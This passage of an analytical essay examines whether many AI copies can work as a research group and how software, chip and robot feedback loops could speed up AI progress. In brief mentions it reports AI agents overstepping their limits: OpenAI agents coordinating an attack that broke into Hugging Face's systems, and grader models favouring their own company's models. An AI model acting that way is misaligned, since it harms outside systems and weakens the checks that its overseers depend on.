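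If the errors remain correlated, an operator can measure them and allow for them. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used the votes of 28 models to work out how many should agree before a group accepts a claim, when wrongly accepting it and wrongly rejecting it aren't equally harmful. Such a rule makes better use of the votes, but even a large committee can't remove the errors its members share.

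### Work that doesn't depend on a vote

This limit applies to pooled judgements, in which every member answers the same question, but not to work that an operator divides into parts. If 1,000 copies of a model each translate a different chapter, the operator still gets 1,000 translated chapters. The copies' sameness affects only the quality of the translations. If the model misunderstands a legal term, the mistake appears in every chapter that uses it, whereas 1,000 human translators would make more varied mistakes.

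The limit also doesn't apply in the same way when a reliable check can pick out a correct answer. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *N* succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For the 13 small models, the chance that at least one copy solved a school mathematics problem rose from 34 per cent with one copy to 54 per cent with 30, while voting produced almost none of that gain. Correlation still matters, because more attempts don't help with a problem that the model never solves.

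A research field needs its members to run experiments in parallel, test results against nature, and pool their judgement about which questions deserve another five years of work. Copies of an AI model can already do the parallel work. They are least convincing as a substitute for the pooled judgement, because a thousand copies' votes for a research plan may provide no more information than one vote.

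### A company of copies

People in an organisation also work against each other. A manager may hide bad news to protect a bonus, or hire unneeded staff to look important. Nick Bostrom's "copy clan", in the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, would avoid such conflicts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed a similar idea in a 2025 essay on fully automated firms. He suggested that a firm of AIs could copy its best workers any number of times, and even its chief executive, so that one mind could oversee every department.

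The clan is defined as having a common goal, but copies of a program don't necessarily share one. Two copies of one model have opposite aims if an estate agent tells one to sell a house for as much as possible and a buyer tells the other to pay as little as possible. The same can happen inside a company, where one copy is told to cut delivery times and another to cut costs. Their dispute would be over company policy, and they would still have an advantage over many human offices because neither copy has a career to protect.

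Sharing a goal and a model would not remove the difficulty of working together. The coding agents that erased each other's work had a common goal and, within each team, ran on the same model. They failed because they didn't know what the others were doing.

Different interests also help human groups catch errors. An outside auditor finds mistakes partly because the sales team doesn't pay her. A copy that audits another copy has no reason to lie, but it may miss the error. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this by having models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders gave less accurate models too much credit, especially models from their own company, because a grader accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. Copies may also agree too readily on something their operator never wanted. The 700 OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face coordinated well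 enough to carry it out.

Genewein and colleagues argue that AI organisations could have flatter hierarchies than human ones, which need many layers because people exchange information slowly. They say an AI chief executive could, in a fairly literal sense, talk to every employee. Suppose a company has 10,000 workers and each manager supervises ten people. It needs 1,111 managers in four layers. If the workers were AI agents that each wrote a daily report of 500 tokens, their chief executive would have 5 million tokens to read each day, about ten times what even very long agent sessions hold today. But 20 copies of the chief executive could read 500 reports each and send summaries to one more copy. The company would then have 21 managers in two layers, though the copy at the top would still work from summaries.

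A shallow hierarchy may also have a hidden drawback if Neil Lawrence is right that narrow bandwidth forces people to form abstractions. An engineer who has one minute with the chief executive has to work out that the bridge is unsafe, because she doesn't have time to recite the sensor readings. The whole company can then use her conclusion. An agent that can forward all the readings has less need to work anything out, so a group of such agents can share a lot of data without reaching a useful conclusion.

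Lawrence's concern is plausible, but it may not apply to today's AI groups, because their limited working memory forces them to summarise as well. It would become more serious if developers removed that limit and let copies exchange everything they had seen.

### The nearest direct tests

No one has tested a large AI group against a comparable human group on the same open-ended problem with equal time. A few recent results come closer to such a test than voting experiments do.

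An AI won the 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament for people and AI systems. The win shows how much AI has improved since Spiro tested models that were well behind the crowd. But entrants in the Cup compete as individuals, and pooled forecasts usually beat most of the individuals who contribute to them. To show that it had overtaken a human group, an AI would have to beat the crowd's combined forecast in more than one tournament, because luck affects who comes first.

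In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Few university departments could write that many papers in a year. Many of the manuscripts come with machine-checkable proofs in Lean, although a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. The Next Web reports that OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. If a specialist needs a week for each manuscript, checking all 722 would take one person about 14 years. Until mathematicians have done much of that checking, the count measures how much the model wrote, and only part of that is established mathematics.

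Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), tested something closer to a research group's whole job. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the two questions had a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and newer models may do better.

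## Whether chips, software and coordination speed each other up

AI research differs from most jobs that agents might take over, because its results can improve the agents themselves. A better training method produces a better model, which may then help find the next method. AI could also speed up its own progress by designing better chips or helping to build factories and power stations. These feedback loops run at very different speeds.

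| Loop | What goes in | What comes out | What delays it | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI agents, human researchers, chips for experiments | Methods that get more from the same chips | Experiments, training runs, human checks | Weeks to months |
| Chip design | Agents that propose and test circuits | Chips that do more per dollar or per watt | Manufacture, testing, installation | A year or more |
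| Factories and power | Robots, machinery, money | More chips, electricity and robots | Construction, scarce parts | Years |

Coordination has no row because it isn't a separate loop. It affects how much research a thousand copies get done compared with one, so it matters most for software.

### Better software on the same chips

Suppose a company buys no more chips and AI does all its research. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then speeds up only if the next doubling in efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the last.

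The simplest model describes this with one number, *r*. Each doubling of the total research effort so far yields *r* doublings of software efficiency. At *r* = 1.2, efficiency doubles when total effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes 1.78/2 = 0.89 times as long, which is 11 per cent less. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and about 35 per cent more time. In general, the time for one doubling divided by the time for the previous one is

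2^(1/*r* − 1).

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 39 months | 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 3.3 years |

When *r* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic: the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a limited time, about nine years at *r* = 1.2. Genewein and colleagues point out that in real, finite systems, frictions usually slow growth long before that point, bending the curve into an S. Nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research, so the later rows of doublings are much less believable than the first few.

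### Is r above 1?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate *r* from past progress. If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. They assume that efficiency tripled each year and that effort did too, because research staff and computing for experiments each grew about threefold. That gives *r* = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, the border between acceleration and fading.

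Whether *r* is above or below 1 can depend on which estimate of software progress is used. The estimates the paper cites include a gain of 2.5 times a year for pretraining at the largest scale and 10 times a year across all of training. If effort still triples, *r* is 0.83 with the lower figure and 2.1 with the higher one. The growth of effort is also uncertain, because the companies publish almost nothing about how much computing their research agents use.

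The simple model also assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, doubling software efficiency less than doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider how much research productivity rises with each point a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With *r* at 1, they calculate that progress can sustain itself only if each point adds at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

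The actual gain was probably less than 15 per cent per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by April 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain from using Claude. That is about 9 per cent per point, whereas 15 per cent would have compounded to more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high. They concluded in September that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger.

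If a strength of 1 marks the point where the software loop sustains itself, 9 per cent corresponds to about 0.6. A loop of that strength can still speed up research as long as the company keeps adding people and chips. In the simple model, a loop of strength *s* eventually makes software progress

1/(1 − *s*)

times as fast as it would be without AI's help. That is twice as fast at 0.5 and two and a half times as fast at 0.6. But the pace then levels off, and if the company stopped adding people and chips, progress would gradually slow down.

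### Researchers without more chips

A company that gained a million AI researchers but no new chips would have trouble keeping them all busy, because AI researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments.

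Suppose a third of a research budget goes to researchers and two thirds to chips for experiments, and each contributes to research in proportion to its cost. Doubling the number of researchers then multiplies total effort by 2^(1/3), an increase of only 26 per cent. Even with full automation and an *r* of 1, the software loop would have a strength of only a third. If researchers and experiments are poor substitutes for each other, each further doubling of researchers helps even less.

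In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour and computing can replace each other by looking at how the mix of the two changed with their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They suggest that companies could gather evidence more easily by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

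One reply to this objection is that better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. This helps a lot if small experiments are a good guide to large models, but they may not be. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work the September paper discusses, found that pretraining methods improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the largest scale. Some improvements may hardly help until a company has enough chips to train large models.

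Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing used for training. With *A* = 4 and *T* = 2, capability is 4. Raising *A* to 100 changes nothing, because the company lacks the chips to use the better algorithms, while raising *T* to 4 takes capability to 16. If AI research were anything like this, a software loop on fixed hardware would soon stall, whatever the value of *r*.

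Another reply, from Davidson and colleagues' work, is that the hardware doesn't have to stay fixed. Their 2026 theory of growth, which the September paper builds on, also includes revenue. Better AI earns more revenue, which the company can spend on data and on chips for training and research. The strengths of these loops add up. With made-up numbers, a software loop of 0.6, a loop of 0.2 through training chips and data, and one of 0.3 through research chips would total 1.1. Progress would then sustain itself even though none of the loops could do so alone. This answers the objection in principle, but progress would be slower, because a company can't use its revenue to buy chips that nobody has made yet, and memory and packaging are already scarce.

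### Duplicated work and harder ideas

A thousand copies may have the same idea at the same time. In the competitions that Meta's agents entered, going from four agents to eight barely raised the score. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their useful daily work by only 1.4. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency still takes 1.78 times as much useful work as the last, so it takes 1.78/1.4 = 1.27 times as long, and progress slows down.

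Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists have found that steady progress takes an ever larger research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. An *r* estimated from past progress already reflects both this problem and duplicated work, because human researchers face both, so subtracting them again would count them twice. But if AI copies think more alike than people do, they would duplicate more work, and an *r* estimated from human research would be too high for them.

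AI may also speed up only part of the work, and by Amdahl's law the rest then limits the overall gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect short-lived "growth spurts", because AI should help most where results are quick to check, such as making a program run faster on a chip. A program that already uses half the chip's capacity can at most double in speed. After that, progress depends on parts of the research where AI agents help less.

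Human review can become the slowest step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this happened at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. The company could have Claude do more of the review, but would then risk missing mistakes that copies of Claude share.

### Measurements from inside the companies

In 2026, the leading companies began to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Most are self-reported.

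| Measure | Value | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Anthropic (self-reported) |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used for internal coding models | Grew 100-fold in the six months to July | OpenAI (self-reported) |
| Productivity gain at Anthropic | 4-fold in April, about 12-fold in October | Staff surveys and polls (self-reported) |
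| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier pace | METR, using Anthropic's data |

The 26 per cent comes from an index in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0, where AI takes no part, to 5, where AI works without human involvement. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" at level 4, where it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the measured work was at level 3 or above, meaning that Claude did at least large parts of it under close direction. None was at level 5.

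Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work. The rise from under 1 per cent is so large that rating errors probably can't explain all of it. The 26 per cent is a share of the work rather than a speed-up, but if that work took no time and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude's help with the rest could raise that figure, and waiting for experiments or reviewers could lower it.

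The productivity polls are much weaker evidence. In its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to judge such gains accurately. It gave the October polls little weight too, because staff answered them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. Taken literally, the 12-fold figure would exceed the ninefold gain that the 15 per cent threshold implies over 16 points. But the October polls asked about a newer internal model, which presumably scores higher on the index and so would need a larger gain to meet the threshold.

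METR then studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which compares the company's recent progress on well-specified tasks with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. As Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, though the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a narrower estimate of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and very tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

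Anthropic itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September document on Claude Opus 5.5 and one of 1.7 times in its document on Haiku 5.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate is higher because it included unreleased Anthropic models. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

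METR's result is the best evidence so far that the software loop has started to matter, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also warns that its index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

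A doubled pace is also compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that progress can't yet sustain itself. In the simple model, a loop with a strength of 0.5 would eventually double the pace of software progress, and the pace would then stop increasing. The two results don't come from fully independent groups, though, because Cunningham works at METR.

Mowshowitz is more alarmed, writing that a naive extrapolation puts AI that can build its own successor without people less than a year away. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in that conclusion. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in a reply quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR found AI couldn't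 yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Extrapolating from a year in which AI mostly assisted people means assuming that it will soon be able to make those contributions alone.

Faster progress on AI research might also help other work less than the index suggests. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms from the broad skills that most of the economy needs. Agents could get much better at tuning training code while improving slowly at settling a dispute between two departments. The narrow skills would be enough to keep the software loop going. They might eventually produce a method that helps with everything, such as one that lets models learn from far fewer examples, but the loop doesn't guarantee that.

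### Better chips

AI already helps with chip design. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that improved circuits in production chips. Large groups of agents suit this work because they can try many circuit layouts in simulation and get a score for each one quickly. The company then has to wait while the factory makes test chips, engineers look for faults and production starts. After that, customers have to install the chips.

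A better design also doesn't improve chips already in use. About 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025 were new that year. If every chip made that year had been 30 per cent more powerful, the world's total computing power from these chips would have been about 20 per cent higher.

Shorter gaps between generations would help more. Chips now become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, which compounds to 69 per cent over the two years between Nvidia's main generations. If AI helped Nvidia release a generation with the same improvement every year, the yearly gain would rise to 69 per cent, but the company would still depend on suppliers of memory and packaging.

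Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a computer model of the economy, connects chip design, software and spending. Investment improves chips and algorithms, AI automates more tasks, output rises, and people invest part of the extra output in AI. Adjustment costs make it more than twice as expensive to expand twice as fast. Users can also set limits on hardware efficiency, and the model includes constraints such as energy supply. *GATE* helps identify which assumptions lead to explosive growth, but it can't show that those assumptions are true. It also leaves out the quality and availability of training data.

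### Robots that build factories

To speed up construction, AI needs machines that can do physical work. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, but it started from a tiny base and the robots are mostly for research and marketing. Robotic arms, which already help build other machines, are on course to double in about eight years.

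Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand became almost unlimited. New robot factories would take at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car factory in the West could take six to ten months.

The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A simple humanoid needs six of one common type, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year. That is enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, assuming no other industry uses any. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more.

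Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if suppliers expand aggressively, but think more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. The Second World War gives some idea of how much urgency can speed up production. Yearly growth in American fighter-plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, but the United States still needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

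These forecasts leave out robots that build robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to shorten the timeline after the first few waves of production. Replacing people in robot factories might not help much at first, because few people would be needed. By their estimate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff, a small workforce for a global industry. Robots would speed up production more by making scarce parts or the machines that produce them.

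Chip factories are harder to expand than robot factories. Reducers, the gears in robot joints, need to be accurate to within micrometres and don't require clean rooms, while advanced chips have features measured in nanometres. Robots could help put up the building and lay the power cables, but chipmakers would still have to wait for specialised equipment and get it working. If capable robots arrive only in the late 2020s, they are unlikely to add much to the supply of chips before the 2030s.

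### Slowing down on purpose

People can also decide to slow the loops. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

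A company that briefly pauses training delays the software loop but does not weaken it. Chips continue to arrive during the pause, so the company can restart with more computing power. If only one company pauses, its competitors can keep training.

Blocking data-centre construction works more slowly than pausing training runs, but its effects last longer, because a cancelled site can take years to replace and a company can resume a paused run at any time. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth 85 billion dollars over three years. That sum is less than a tenth of what companies expected to spend on AI in 2026 alone, so the cancellations have probably had little effect on the total supply of computing so far.
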